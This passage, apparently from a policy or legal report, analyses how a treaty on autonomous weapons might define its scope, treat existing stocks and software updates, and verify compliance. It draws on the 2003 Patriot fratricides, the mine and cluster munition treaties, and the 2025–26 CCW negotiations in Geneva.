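The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record and published a summary in January 2005. It considered the system a substantial success against Iraqi ballistic missiles. But it found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, that batteries shared too little information with the rest of the air-defence network, and that the system operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. That approach suited an attack by many missiles at once, but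 in Iraq there were only nine missile engagements in about a month, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control.

The imbalance explains how a good system could kill friendly aircrew. With around 60 batteries watching so many flights, the board noted, the opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft could run into the millions. For an illustrative two million observations and one fatal error per million:

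observations × error rate = 2,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2 wrongful launches

Knowing that almost everything in the sky was friendly would have helped a commander decide whether to leave automatic mode. A commander who had heard only that the software was right 999,999 times out of a million would have seen no reason to do so.

Paragraph 25 would probably cover only one of the two fatal incidents in March and April. Near Karbala, Patriot was in automatic mode, which fits the paragraph's main sentence, and the crew had not determined a target, so the exclusion would not apply. The crew that fired at the Tornado had approved a particular track, so the American army could argue that its personnel had determined the specific target and that the exclusion applied. The human failings were much the same in both cases, as people had too little information and trusted the software's classification too much.

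A role-based rule would cover both shootings. It would apply not only to the two crews but also to those who sent a battery into the field without its communications equipment and those who trained its crew to trust the screen. It is less clear whether a duty drafted for "those who plan or decide upon an attack" would extend to the people who wrote the training course.

System-based duties might also have helped. The over-general criteria were a design fault that realistic testing could have found before any crew faced a decision. The current American directive already requires such testing, which the Congressional Research Service says must include adversaries who adapt. Duties of this sort apply most naturally to a class of equipment, but the directive covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, so the testing requirement applies to Patriot in any firing mode.

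### Whether air-defence practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that the record of air defence should change how people think about the debate. They examined 28 air-defence systems and a series of failures, including the Patriot shootings. They found that as states automated more of the work, operators kept a role that looks small but is extremely difficult. An operator has to understand how the system classifies what it detects, know what is happening in the surrounding air, and question the system's recommendations when necessary, often within seconds. Few people can do all of this after hours of watching a screen that shows no activity.

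Their larger claim is that governments made a diminished human role seem acceptable over several decades by buying the systems, training crews to use them and still describing the result as human control. Governments rarely announced that they would accept less control. States in Geneva then treated these weapons as unproblematic and focused on future ones.

Britain's 2018 interpretation excluded Phalanx from the debate, and supporters of a cumulative definition openly wanted to exempt existing weapons. A government that wants this exemption will judge a proposed duty partly by whether its own crews could meet it.

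It is harder to show that practice lowered an accepted standard, because that requires evidence that a higher one existed. Navies were using mines in large numbers more than a century ago, and mines gave the people who laid them less control than a Phalanx crew has. A crew that switches on a gun for two minutes as missiles approach may have more control than the sailors who mined a strait in 1915. To support their claim, Bode and Watts need to compare today's crews with earlier air-defence gunners, who aimed and fired by hand. Direct control has clearly declined since then, while the ability to hit a missile has greatly improved.

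Official reactions to the 2003 shootings are also mixed evidence for Bode and Watts. The Defense Science Board did not accept what had happened as normal and wanted more operator control. But John Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on the aftermath, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are bad at monitoring automatic systems and that the army's training had still not caught up. His argument supports Bode and Watts, since an institution can state a high standard and continue to operate below it.

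States that accept limited human control in air defence need not accept it elsewhere. They justify automatic fire at incoming missiles on the grounds that nothing slower would work and that the targets are plainly weapons. Neither reason applies to a munition that loiters over a town for six hours. Bode and Watts show convincingly that existing weapons shape the definitions governments offer, and that human control over air defence can be poor. If they also mean that governments now accept the same low standard for every use of force, their claim goes beyond their evidence.

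### A broad class with lighter duties for defensive systems

On 31 August 2026 Czechia asked the group to take care that the characterisation would not automatically cover defensive systems that work under strict time constraints. According to the United Nations transcript, its examples were air and missile defence and the active protection systems that shoot down rockets fired at vehicles. Czechia thought that whether a weapon is covered should depend on what people and the machine each do in a particular operation, as well as on the weapon's technical architecture.

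The Stop Killer Robots campaign's *Box I* (2025) instead urged states to keep a broad characterisation and to write both prohibitions and positive obligations within it. Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 2* that several governments had already said in March 2025 that a cumulative definition would leave out many systems the group ought to consider. Varella also reports that many delegations stressed in September that a broad class would not mean banning everything in it.

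The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles. The draft that Human Rights Watch (2026) defended called for limits on scale, type of target, time and space. Phalanx, a ship-mounted gun that fires for a few seconds at incoming missiles, would meet nearly all of these limits without modification. Its owner would still have to train the crew, test the gun and keep a way to switch it off.

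This arrangement is better than an exemption, which would have removed the special duties on training and testing from Patriot, a weapon that needed them. Patriot is the sort of defensive system Czechia had in mind, and it killed three allied airmen while operating in its intended role under strict time constraints. Pentagon policy exempts supervised defensive weapons only from the senior review, so even a government with many such weapons can meet this lighter set of duties.

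Czechia's worry is still reasonable, because a later conference could tighten the rules for every weapon in the class. A state that depends on missile defence has no guarantee that its duties will stay light. A clause stating which duties apply to defensive systems would give it some assurance, but drafters would then have to define "defensive", which is not easy. A Patriot battery can shoot down an aircraft that isn't attacking anyone, and an army can place the battery so that it covers the enemy's side of the border.

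### Weapons that change category

The main sentence of paragraph 25 applies to weapons based on what they can do, so it covers a Patriot battery in both firing modes. But the exclusion depends on what personnel have determined for a particular attack. A government can claim that the battery is outside the class when the crew approves one track, but the battery is back in the class when the crew changes mode, so its status could change several times in one night.

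Drafters could prevent this by deleting the exclusion and relying on capability alone. Patriot would then stay in the class permanently, as would any missile that can search for a target, even if its users only ever fired it at targets they had already identified. Keeping the exclusion leaves those missiles out but makes a weapon's status depend on the details of each use. A state could reduce this problem by applying testing and training duties to any weapon with the capability and using the exclusion only for duties that concern a particular attack. The elements, as far as the chair explained them, do not separate the two kinds of duty.

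The change of mode causes less trouble for a role-based rule, because the duty exists in both modes and only its content differs. A crew that approves launches must have the time and information to refuse one. In automatic mode, the important decision is whether to switch it on, and whoever decides has to consider how many friendly aircraft are in the air and how likely a missile attack is. However, crews also need to know who may change the mode and what they must check first, and a general duty of judgement doesn't specify either, so an army has to write both into its orders.

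In the Karbala shooting, the officer who ordered the launchers to readiness apparently did not intend to fire at anything. A lawyer who began with paragraph 25 would establish that the battery was in the class. To find out why the pilot died, the lawyer would still have to ask who had left the battery in automatic mode and whether the officer knew it was in that mode.

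## What happens to existing stocks and upgraded weapons

After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to keep the system and change its software, displays and training. Governments that adopt a new rule will face a similar choice about every existing weapon the rule covers. They can exempt the weapon, give themselves time to comply, modify it, restrict its use or destroy it.

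A system-based rule can make the decision about existing stocks urgent. If the rule bans possession, an army that holds the banned weapons is in breach from the first day, even if they never leave the depot, so the drafters have to say what should happen to them and by when. A role-based rule applies only when somebody plans or carries out an attack. A commander can often comply immediately by ordering a shorter flight or a smaller search area, although training thousands of crews takes longer.

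| Option | Under a system-based rule | Under a role-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Drafters name weapon types or set a cut-off date | Hard to justify, since the duty does not depend on a weapon's age |
| Allow time | Owners keep the weapon until a deadline | Armies get time to rewrite manuals and train crews |
| Modify | Owners remove the function that puts the weapon in the class | Owners add what people need, such as a better display or a timer |
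| Restrict use | Possible, but officials must first decide which weapons are covered | The usual method, through orders and software limits |
| Destroy | The usual end for a banned weapon | Needed only if nobody could ever use the weapon as the duty requires |

Exempting existing weapons is probably the easiest option to agree on, but also the one that would work worst in practice. A cut-off date would encourage armies to keep old weapons in service and fit them with new software. If drafters need an exemption to get an agreement, they could at least end it for any weapon whose owner changes how it finds or attacks targets.

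Restricting use should cost much less than replacing weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 debate on human control, the ICRC said that limits on targets, area and time reflect what armed forces already do with any weapon, "including existing autonomous weapons". Britain noted that control measures can apply to the system itself or to how and in what environment it is used. An army could program the radar-hunting munition not to cross a boundary, or order crews to launch it only from points where it cannot reach a town. The programmed boundary works even when a crew is careless, but the order is easier to change when the front line moves.

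A strict enough rule on the human role can still make existing weapons unusable without modification. If people had to be able to intervene throughout a weapon's flight, armies could not lawfully launch munitions that lack a radio link. They would have to add a link or retire the munitions.

### Deadlines in the mine and cluster munition treaties

The Mine Ban Treaty requires each state to destroy its stockpile within four years of becoming bound by the treaty, with no extensions. States have ten years to clear mined land and can request extensions of up to ten years at a time. The Convention on Cluster Munitions allows more time to destroy stockpiles, with a deadline of eight years and extensions of up to four. Its clearance deadline is also ten years, with extensions of up to five.

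Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, mostly on time. Every party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions that had declared a stockpile had destroyed it by December 2023, when Peru finished. Those stockpiles held about 1.5 million munitions.

The exceptions mostly had practical causes. Greece missed its 2008 deadline for destroying its stockpiled mines, and Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline. Ukraine had millions of small mines filled with a liquid explosive that gives off toxic fumes when it burns. Greece sent mines to a plant in Bulgaria, where an explosion killed 15 people in October 2014.

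Mine clearance has gone much more slowly than stockpile destruction. In 2014 the parties to the Mine Ban Treaty set a goal of finishing clearance by 2025, but around 30 still had mined land that year. Armies know what is in their depots but often have poor records of what they buried. Most autonomous weapons are also in depots, so the stockpile record is the better guide for them, except for sea mines and any munitions that forces leave dormant in the field.

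The Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions have both recently lost members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. They cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

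Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines before they left the Mine Ban Treaty. They can now use mines again, but first they have to make or buy them. A state that had complied with a rule on autonomous weapons by deleting software could reload it within hours of leaving, so destruction deadlines would provide much less security for software than they did for mines.

### Deferrals for older mines

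The CCW's own precedent is milder. Amended Protocol II, agreed in 1996, regulates mines without banning them. It requires anti-personnel mines to produce a metal-detector signal at least as strong as that of eight grams of iron. Manufacturers had to build detectable material into mines made after 1 January 1997, but owners of older mines could attach it before laying them. The American army, for example, glued a steel washer to the base of its mostly plastic M14 mines.

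The protocol also requires many anti-personnel mines to self-destruct within 30 days and to deactivate within 120 days if that fails. It allows small failure rates. Forces can still lay mines without these features by hand if they mark, fence and guard the area. An owner could therefore modify an old mine or accept limits on where to lay it.

States that could not comply immediately could defer both requirements for older mines for up to nine years. In the meantime, they had to minimise their use of mines that did not comply. The nine years ran from the protocol's entry into force in December 1998, not from the date each state joined, so all deferrals ended in December 2007. Russia, which joined in 2005, had less than three years.

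China, Pakistan and Russia all used the deferral, and none of them has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. This is the best argument for a transition period, because states with large stocks may accept a rule that gives them time to adapt those stocks. But the deferral also allowed them to keep laying mines for nine years that were too dangerous under the protocol's own standard.

No CCW protocol requires states to destroy their stockpiles. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, for instance, bans using and transferring the weapons but does not mention keeping them.

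### The paragraph on stockpiles

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems came close to going further with its December 2025 draft, which would have barred states from stockpiling systems that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, except for the minimum quantity needed for training and countermeasures.

The draft required states to destroy only these retained weapons, once they no longer needed them. It set no deadline or procedure for disposing of the rest. A state with a forbidden weapon in its depots would have been in breach immediately, whereas the mine and cluster munition treaties give states years to destroy their stocks.

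In practice, the paragraph might not have led any state to remove weapons from its stocks. Very few weapons have no lawful use anywhere, because a munition that would be unlawful to use over a city can often be used lawfully over open sea. Each government would also have decided for itself whether it owned a weapon with no lawful use.

Acheson reports that observers at a January 2026 consultation still thought the exception for training and countermeasures was a loophole. When the chair explained that it came from the cluster munitions treaty, some replied that the cases differ, because the draft would let states keep weapons that IHL already forbids them to use. That objection isn't decisive, because the Chemical Weapons Convention lets states keep small amounts of the most dangerous agents to develop protection against them, even though using chemical weapons had been unlawful for decades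 when states agreed to it. One participant made the stronger objection that the draft had left out the cluster munitions treaty's reporting duties. Without reports, outsiders cannot tell a training stock from an arsenal. A "minimum quantity" limit also means little for software, since an army can copy one retained program onto any number of drones.

By 2 September 2026 this had become paragraph 34, and even its supporters were unsure how it would work. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Ukraine asked whether the paragraph was meant to match the "never under any circumstances" obligations in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. If so, Ukraine wanted the same wording. If not, it thought the group was creating another standard whose limits needed more work. Australia could accept the paragraph on the basis that a later negotiation would settle the details, including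 the exception for countermeasures. Japan agreed with the purpose but supported a French proposal to limit the text to systems "incapable of being used" lawfully and a South Korean proposal to change the verb.

The chair removed the paragraph the next morning because of the dispute over "shall" and "should". According to the United Nations transcript, he also said that the paragraph "may become part of future negotiations on a possible instrument". Brazil and Belgium joined Austria in regretting the deletion, and Brazil expected future work to resolve the issue. Armenia regretted that the draft did not address the transfer and diversion of these weapons.

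The paragraph does not seem to have returned before the report was adopted. In den Bosch's summary of the adopted report for the preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations transcript, includes no duty to give up stocks. Human Rights Watch found restrictions in the report on systems that cannot comply with the law, but did not mention a ban on possessing them. A protocol that followed the September elements closely would therefore let states keep every weapon they own and would regulate how they use it. The drafters who start in March 2027 could still restore the paragraph, ideally with a deadline and a duty to report.

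### How a legal review works

The September elements did keep a provision on legal reviews, which matter more for existing weapons than the lost paragraph would have. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". States organise this differently, but a review usually goes roughly like this:

1. Officials decide whether the item is a weapon, or a means or method of warfare, and whether it is new to their own forces. A missile that other armies have used for 20 years is new to the state buying it.
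2. Engineers and future users describe what it does, how forces expect to use it and how it performed in tests.
3. Lawyers check whether a treaty that binds their state bans or restricts weapons of that type.
4. They apply the general rules, asking whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering, and whether users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.
5. They reject it, approve it or approve it with conditions, such as using it only at sea. Somebody then has to write the conditions into manuals and training.

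A review covers a weapon's expected use. It doesn't approve any particular attack, so a commander using a reviewed weapon still has to apply IHL to each attack.

Because Article 36 refers to new weapons, lawyers generally do not read it as requiring a state to review weapons it already owned when it joined the protocol. A state may therefore never review an old weapon unless someone modifies it. The December draft called for states to review any modification with "a significant impact" on how a system identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

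The argument was then mostly about which adjective to use. Stop Killer Robots' statement to the March session, *Box IV* (2026), asked the group to delete "significant" because it invited permissive readings. By September the draft used "substantial", which worried Belgium and Mexico. Britain preferred "material" because reviewers already know that standard, and Mozambique also thought it clearer. The chair then adopted "material".

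Some delegations wanted to delete the provision on modifications or merge it with the one on new weapons. Ukraine objected that the two provisions cover different subjects, and called the modifications provision an important safeguard against misuse. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security suggested that reviews of modifications should ensure "continued" compliance, which would make clear that an earlier approval can expire.

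The duty to conduct reviews will differ between states. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, stated on 4 September that each state would conduct the reviews in accordance with its own obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. But Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

### A drone that learns to search

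Suppose an army buys 5,000 small attack drones. A pilot flies each one by video and chooses what it hits. The army's lawyers review the drone once, as a remotely controlled weapon, and approve it. Over the next two years the manufacturer sends several software updates, and one of them lets the drone search an area and attack vehicles that match a stored profile.

| Update | In the class under paragraph 25? | New legal review? | New duty under a role-based rule |
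|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier video picture | No | Probably not | None, or very little |
| Lock on an object the pilot has marked | Probably not | Probably, since it changes how the drone attacks | Know how often the lock fails |
| Search mode, installed but switched off | Yes, if the crew can switch it on | Yes | Decide who may switch it on, and train them first |
| Search mode in use | Yes | Already due | Choose the area, flight time and target profile |
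| Retrained recognition software | Still in | Yes, if its errors change materially | Learn the new pattern of errors |

The drone most plausibly enters the class when a technician installs the search mode. Paragraph 25 is a test of capability, so the army's reason for buying the drone and any standing order to leave the new mode off are irrelevant. But the drone must already have the capability. Almost any drone with a camera and a processor could search for targets after a suitable update, so counting potential capability would bring most of the world's military drones and many toy drones into the class.

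A locked feature is a harder case. If the manufacturer ships the search mode to all 5,000 drones but only the manufacturer can supply the code to unlock it, the army can argue that its drones are not yet capable of searching. That argument would be weak if the army could get the code by telephone during a battle.

In American practice the change comes later, because the senior review required by the Pentagon's directive depends on how forces intend a weapon to work. The drones could therefore carry the search mode for years without that review, as long as nobody intended to use it.

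A legal review should come before any of this, ideally before the army accepts the update. But armies tend to do their checks when they buy equipment. A SIPRI briefing in UNODA's event listings describes procurement as the stage at which states specify how people and machines will interact, review weapons and test them. The drones went through procurement two years earlier. The update may arrive under a maintenance contract, and the first person to see it may be a technician who is responsible for installing it, not for assessing whether it makes the drone a different weapon.

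The manufacturer knows what it changed, so the army could require it to declare any update that affects how the drone finds, chooses or attacks targets. The army could then refuse to load the update until a lawyer and a test team had approved it. Whether an outsider could detect an undeclared change is a separate question about software inspection.

The lawyers would also need to see the target profiles. A unit could change the weapon a great deal without changing its software, by replacing a profile of tanks with one of pickup trucks or people. A rule that required review only of code changes would not cover this.

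The search mode is also hard to test. Stop Killer Robots warned in March that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. That seems too pessimistic about what testers can learn about trained software, but a good simulated result is weak evidence of how the software will behave in a landscape nobody simulated. Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific institute asked for tests in "representative and anticipated" environments. If the army had tested the drone in the desert and then sent it to a city, the results would be of little use.

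Suppose the lawyers find that the search mode would be unlawful, perhaps because a new protocol bans autonomous weapons that target people and the update includes a target profile for people. A system-based rule would forbid the army to install the update. If it is already on the drones, the army has to remove it, which takes days, so a transition period of four or eight years would make no sense. The army keeps all 5,000 drones and goes back to flying them by video. Because it could reinstall the update just as fast, there is good reason to require it to delete its stored copies too.

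If the search mode is lawful, a system-based rule might require the new review, more tests and different training, and perhaps a fresh export licence for drones that the army resells. A role-based rule applies whether or not the drone has become a new weapon. The pilot used to look at each target just before the strike. With the search mode on, the commander has to make most of that judgement before launch, and needs to know what else in the area resembles the profile. An army that cannot yet train its commanders to do this can comply by ordering them to leave the mode off.

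Later updates raise the same problem more gradually. Observers at the January consultation worried that developers update AI systems continuously, and asked for new training and technical support when the systems change. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on the example of cyber weapons, which also keep evolving, to help determine when a learning system needs another review.

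A run of small changes can add up. Say that the search mode wrongly matches 1% of civilian vehicles when the lawyers approve it, and that they treat any increase of less than 15% in that rate as immaterial. If each of the next ten updates raises the rate by a tenth, none of them triggers a review, but the final rate is

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%

The drone would then make more than two and a half times as many false matches as the version the lawyers approved. The army can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that passed a review, rather than with the version it replaces. On these figures, the second update would trigger a review, because two increases of a tenth compound to 21%.

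## How compliance with each rule could be checked

An army's own lawyers can compare a drone's new software with the last version they approved, but a rival government or a treaty inspector would normally see only the drone. Outsiders can observe different things under the two kinds of rule, and in both cases they can observe less than arms control inspectors are used to.

### Counting weapons and inspecting software

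Inspections work well when a forbidden weapon is physically different from a permitted one. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union could go on building the SS-25 missile but not the SS-20, which had a similar first stage. American inspectors outside the factory at Votkinsk X-rayed canisters leaving it to check what was inside. The factory could not quickly switch from one missile to the other, so an inspection that found no SS-20s remained good evidence of compliance for a long time.

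Inspectors can also rely on sampling. If a share p of a stockpile breaks the rule and inspectors open n crates at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2% of the crates in a stockpile contain banned mines, inspectors who open 150 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those crates. The result remains useful only if the stockpile stays much the same after the visit. An army with 5,000 drones that can search for targets could delete the search mode before a visit and reload it the day after, so the inspectors' result would hold only for the day of the visit.

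The main attempt to deal with this problem is an early paper, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, by Gubrud and Altmann (2013), two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics who campaign on the subject. They point out that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be easy to check, because inspectors could see that a vehicle had no room for a crew. A ban that still allows remote control would be much harder to check, because converting a permitted weapon might be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and far too intrusive to try.

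An inspector would need the source code, some assurance that the same code runs on the weapon, and enough time to find an option that the programmers had hidden. Governments are unlikely to agree to this. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on 4 September 2026 that nothing in the group's report should be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Paragraph 25 makes inspection harder because it covers a weapon whose search mode is switched off, and an inspector cannot see that mode.

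An inspector can sometimes tell from the hardware that a weapon cannot be controlled after launch. For example, the inspector can see that a munition with a radar seeker has no radio receiver, and so cannot receive commands. But the inspection would not show whether crews fire it at one known radar or let it search for targets.

Large programmes are also hard to hide. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, propose adding routine inspections of the places where states develop, test, make and store such weapons. They expect national intelligence agencies to notice any forbidden activity big enough to be a strategic threat. This is plausible for a swarm meant to attack warships, which would need long trials at sea, but much less so for a small drone, because a test of its search mode looks like any other drone flight and an army at war can test it in combat.

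After a drone attack, investigators may have the wreckage. If the drone kept following a moving truck after jamming had cut its link to the pilot, it was steering itself. But observers on the ground can't tell whether the drone found the truck itself or followed one its pilot had marked. Only the drone's memory chip would show which happened, if it survived the explosion.

### The missing evidence of a decision

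Suppose two commanders launch the same radar-hunting munition at the same town. One has a recent survey of everything there that emits a signal, and the other has not asked for one. If both munitions hit military radars, the damage is identical, and satellite images will not show which commander broke a role-based rule. The evidence is in orders, logs and people's memories, and the state under suspicion holds nearly all of it.

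Courts have had this difficulty with ordinary artillery. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the Croatian general Ante Gotovina over the 1995 shelling of Knin and other towns. The trial judges convicted him in 2011, relying heavily on shells that had landed more than 200 metres from any military target. The appeal judges acquitted him the following year because they found that nothing in the evidence justified the 200-metre figure.

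A court judging an autonomous attack would be in a similar position. The proposed limits on area and duration contain no numbers, so a prosecutor with a complete record of a six-hour flight would still have to persuade the judges that six hours was too long.

### Sealed records of each engagement

Since nobody can show in advance that a weapon lacks an autonomous mode, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a person ordered a particular attack. They wanted a treaty under which a person must select every target, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming missiles and shells. Their scheme would work roughly like this:

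1. The control console saves what the operator saw and which commands it received, along with video of the operator's hands and view of the console. It also saves codes for the operator and the responsible commander, who might carry them in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.
2. The state keeps the part of this record that covers the selection of the target, the order to attack and the moments just before.
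3. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is public, stores a hash of the record and the time of the order. A hash is a short code that a formula computes from a file.
4. A second box on the weapon logs the time of firing and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends it the first code by radio.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work and copy the codes into a central store.

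If investigators later suspect that a weapon acted alone, the organisation asks the state for the record and makes two comparisons. With H for the hash formula,

H(record produced) = hash stored

time of order < time of firing

Changing a single bit of the record would change its hash. With a modern 256-bit hash, the chance of an altered record matching by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A state could refuse to produce the record, but the stored hash would prove that one had existed. If the weapon's box logged a shot without receiving a hash from a console, investigators would have good reason to think that nobody had ordered it.

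The secrecy provisions are well thought out. The state keeps its video and software, and the organisation holds only codes, which Gubrud and Altmann say would be gibberish to anyone who stole them. That is slightly too optimistic, because each code comes with a time, and a thief who knew which console the codes came from could work out when and how often a unit had fired.

The scheme has more serious weaknesses. A hash can show that nobody has altered a record since the box sealed it, but a state could have fed the box staged video. It could also fire weapons that it never registered. Jamming could stop the console's code from reaching the weapon, which would make a lawful attack look like a violation. An exploding munition destroys its box. Gubrud and Altmann also assume that costs will not be excessive. That was easier to believe in 2013, when armed drones were expensive aircraft, than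 it is now, when armies order guidance kits by the tens of thousands.

It is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. Even a perfect record would show only that someone pressed the button after seeing certain images, not that the person exercised judgement. The recorded video would at least let investigators see how long the operator looked and how clear the picture was.

As it stands, the scheme doesn't fit the September 2026 elements, because they allow weapons that find their own targets after launch. But the same seal could protect a launch record. Before releasing the radar-hunting munition, the crew would seal the target profile, the boundary of the search area, the maximum flight time and the intelligence the commander used. This would need no radio link and no box on the munition.

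Gubrud and Altmann called their scheme a "conceptual sketch" and reported no trial of it. Software companies use hashes every day to check that downloads are intact. The boxes are difficult to engineer because they have to survive battle and resist tampering by their owners.

In Geneva on 2 September 2026, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed a lighter check, without seals or inspectors. According to the United Nations transcript, they suggested that states should keep "records such as operational logs" in enough detail to review how a weapon had functioned. An investigator from the army that kept the logs could use them, but a foreign government would have to trust that nobody had edited them.

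Along with good records, checking compliance requires people who can judge them consistently. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran four workshops for delegates during that session, using realistic scenarios and questions about IHL. Such exercises could show whether lawyers from different states reach the same answer from the same facts, as any shared system of investigation would require.

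### What the Geneva texts provide

None of the drafts proposed an inspectorate. Under the December 2025 version by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating, reporting and acting on incidents that might involve violations of international humanitarian law. The reports would have gone up a state's own chain of command, so outsiders would still have had nothing to check.

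The chair shortened the paragraph on 3 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he explained that it now kept only the essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". That afternoon Britain pointed out that, with investigation, reporting and appropriate action removed, the sentence no longer included the mechanisms' purpose. The United Nations transcript also records a disagreement over the verb. The United States wanted to replace "must" with "need to" because it did not think the paragraph reflected an existing legal obligation. Britain and South Korea agreed, Russia preferred "are encouraged to", and Panama wanted to keep "must".

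Ukraine had argued the day before that the duties to suppress violations and to have effective means of investigating them are customary law and do not fall exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Ukraine has the better case on the first point, at least for the worst violations, because the Geneva Conventions have required states to search for and try suspects since 1949.

In January, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticized the December draft for dropping a requirement that effects be traceable and explainable. Both words later returned to the draft, but neither is in the adopted report. Pakistan said it could not see how states would ensure accountability without traceability. Britain pointed out that "traceability", as a technical term, generally does not refer to finding the person who made the decision.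 An investigator also has to find that person, and the December draft's "responsible chain of human command and control" was meant to make that possible.

| Mechanism | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Internal investigation and reporting | Required | Probably a shorter reference to internal mechanisms |
| Responsible chain of human command | Required | Very probably kept |
| Voluntary exchange of practice on legal reviews | Encouraged | Unconfirmed |
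| Traceability | Absent | Absent |

Nobody objected to the chain of command on 3 September, and the chair's later summary of the report includes measures on responsibility and accountability. The evidence that the paragraph on internal mechanisms survived is indirect. The draft of 3 September ran to paragraph 47, but Türkiye's statement the next evening placed the recommendations at paragraph 46, so the elements had apparently lost two paragraphs. The reported deletions of the ban on unpredictable effects and of the references to design and development would account for both. If so, the paragraph on internal mechanisms survived as paragraph 45, though it is unclear whether it still says "must".

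A chain of command matters because a commander can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. SIPRI (2022) covers this doctrine in a study of human responsibility for autonomous weapons. Because a munition is not a subordinate, however, prosecutors would still have to find a person who had done something wrong.

Britain thought the main value of the provision on legal reviews was the voluntary exchange of practice, which it expected to build confidence in other states' standards. The December draft let states withhold information for security or commercial reasons. A government can learn from such exchanges how an ally reviews weapons, but not whether a particular weapon passed. Similar work goes on outside the convention. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* supports a Canadian-led working group on accountability, one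 of three that states set up under the non-binding political declaration on military AI.

A stronger system would need a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" at the November conference.

### Whether a rule is worth having if nobody can verify it

Gubrud and Altmann begin with the worry that a state that breaks an agreement may gain an advantage in war over one that keeps it. Sceptics conclude that a rule nobody can check restrains only honest governments. They can cite the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and joined it, then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years.

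The usual reply is that much of the law of war works without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, which states regularly respect. But an army gives up very little by obeying these bans and would give up much more by renouncing drones that can find targets despite jamming, which makes the examples less convincing.

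The reply is more convincing for duties on people. Armies teach distinction and proportionality, write them into orders and punish some soldiers who ignore them, and commanders are occasionally tried in court. Armies have their own reasons to enforce these rules, since troops who fire without judgement also kill their own side and waste ammunition. A duty to limit a munition's search area could work in the same way, without depot inspections.

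But this system is under great strain. The Brussels Times' *International humanitarian law 'on brink of collapse', warns report* describes a Geneva Academy study that found a surge of grave violations against civilians over two years. Inspections would have done little to prevent these violations, because people can torture prisoners or bomb homes with lawful weapons. The study is better evidence for more prosecutions than for dropping rules that inspectors cannot verify.

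### Evading a rule and proving a breach

A system-based rule is easier to evade before anyone fires, by redesigning the weapon or hiding one of its modes. These methods don't work against a role-based rule, but an army can comply on paper by having someone sign for each attack.

After an incident, a rule about the system is often easier to check than a rule about the human role. If a treaty banned anti-personnel autonomous weapons and investigators recovered a drone with a working search mode and a target profile of people, they would have proved most of their case without knowing anything about the commander. The owner might claim that somebody else had loaded the software, but would have to explain how.

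That advantage shrinks under paragraph 25 if the exclusion for a specific target or group of targets applies. To show that a missile was in the class during a particular attack, investigators would have to know what the attackers had determined beforehand, so they would need the same orders and testimony as under a role-based rule.

Drafters could make a role-based rule easier to enforce by making record-keeping a separate duty. Suppose a radar-hunting munition destroys a civilian airport's radar. Airport staff know the time and place of the impact. If the state produces a sealed launch record with a two-hour limit, and other evidence shows that the launch happened five hours before the impact, investigators know that the munition operated past its limit and can ask why. If the state has no record, investigators may never learn what the commander knew, but they can prove that the state broke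 its duty to keep one.
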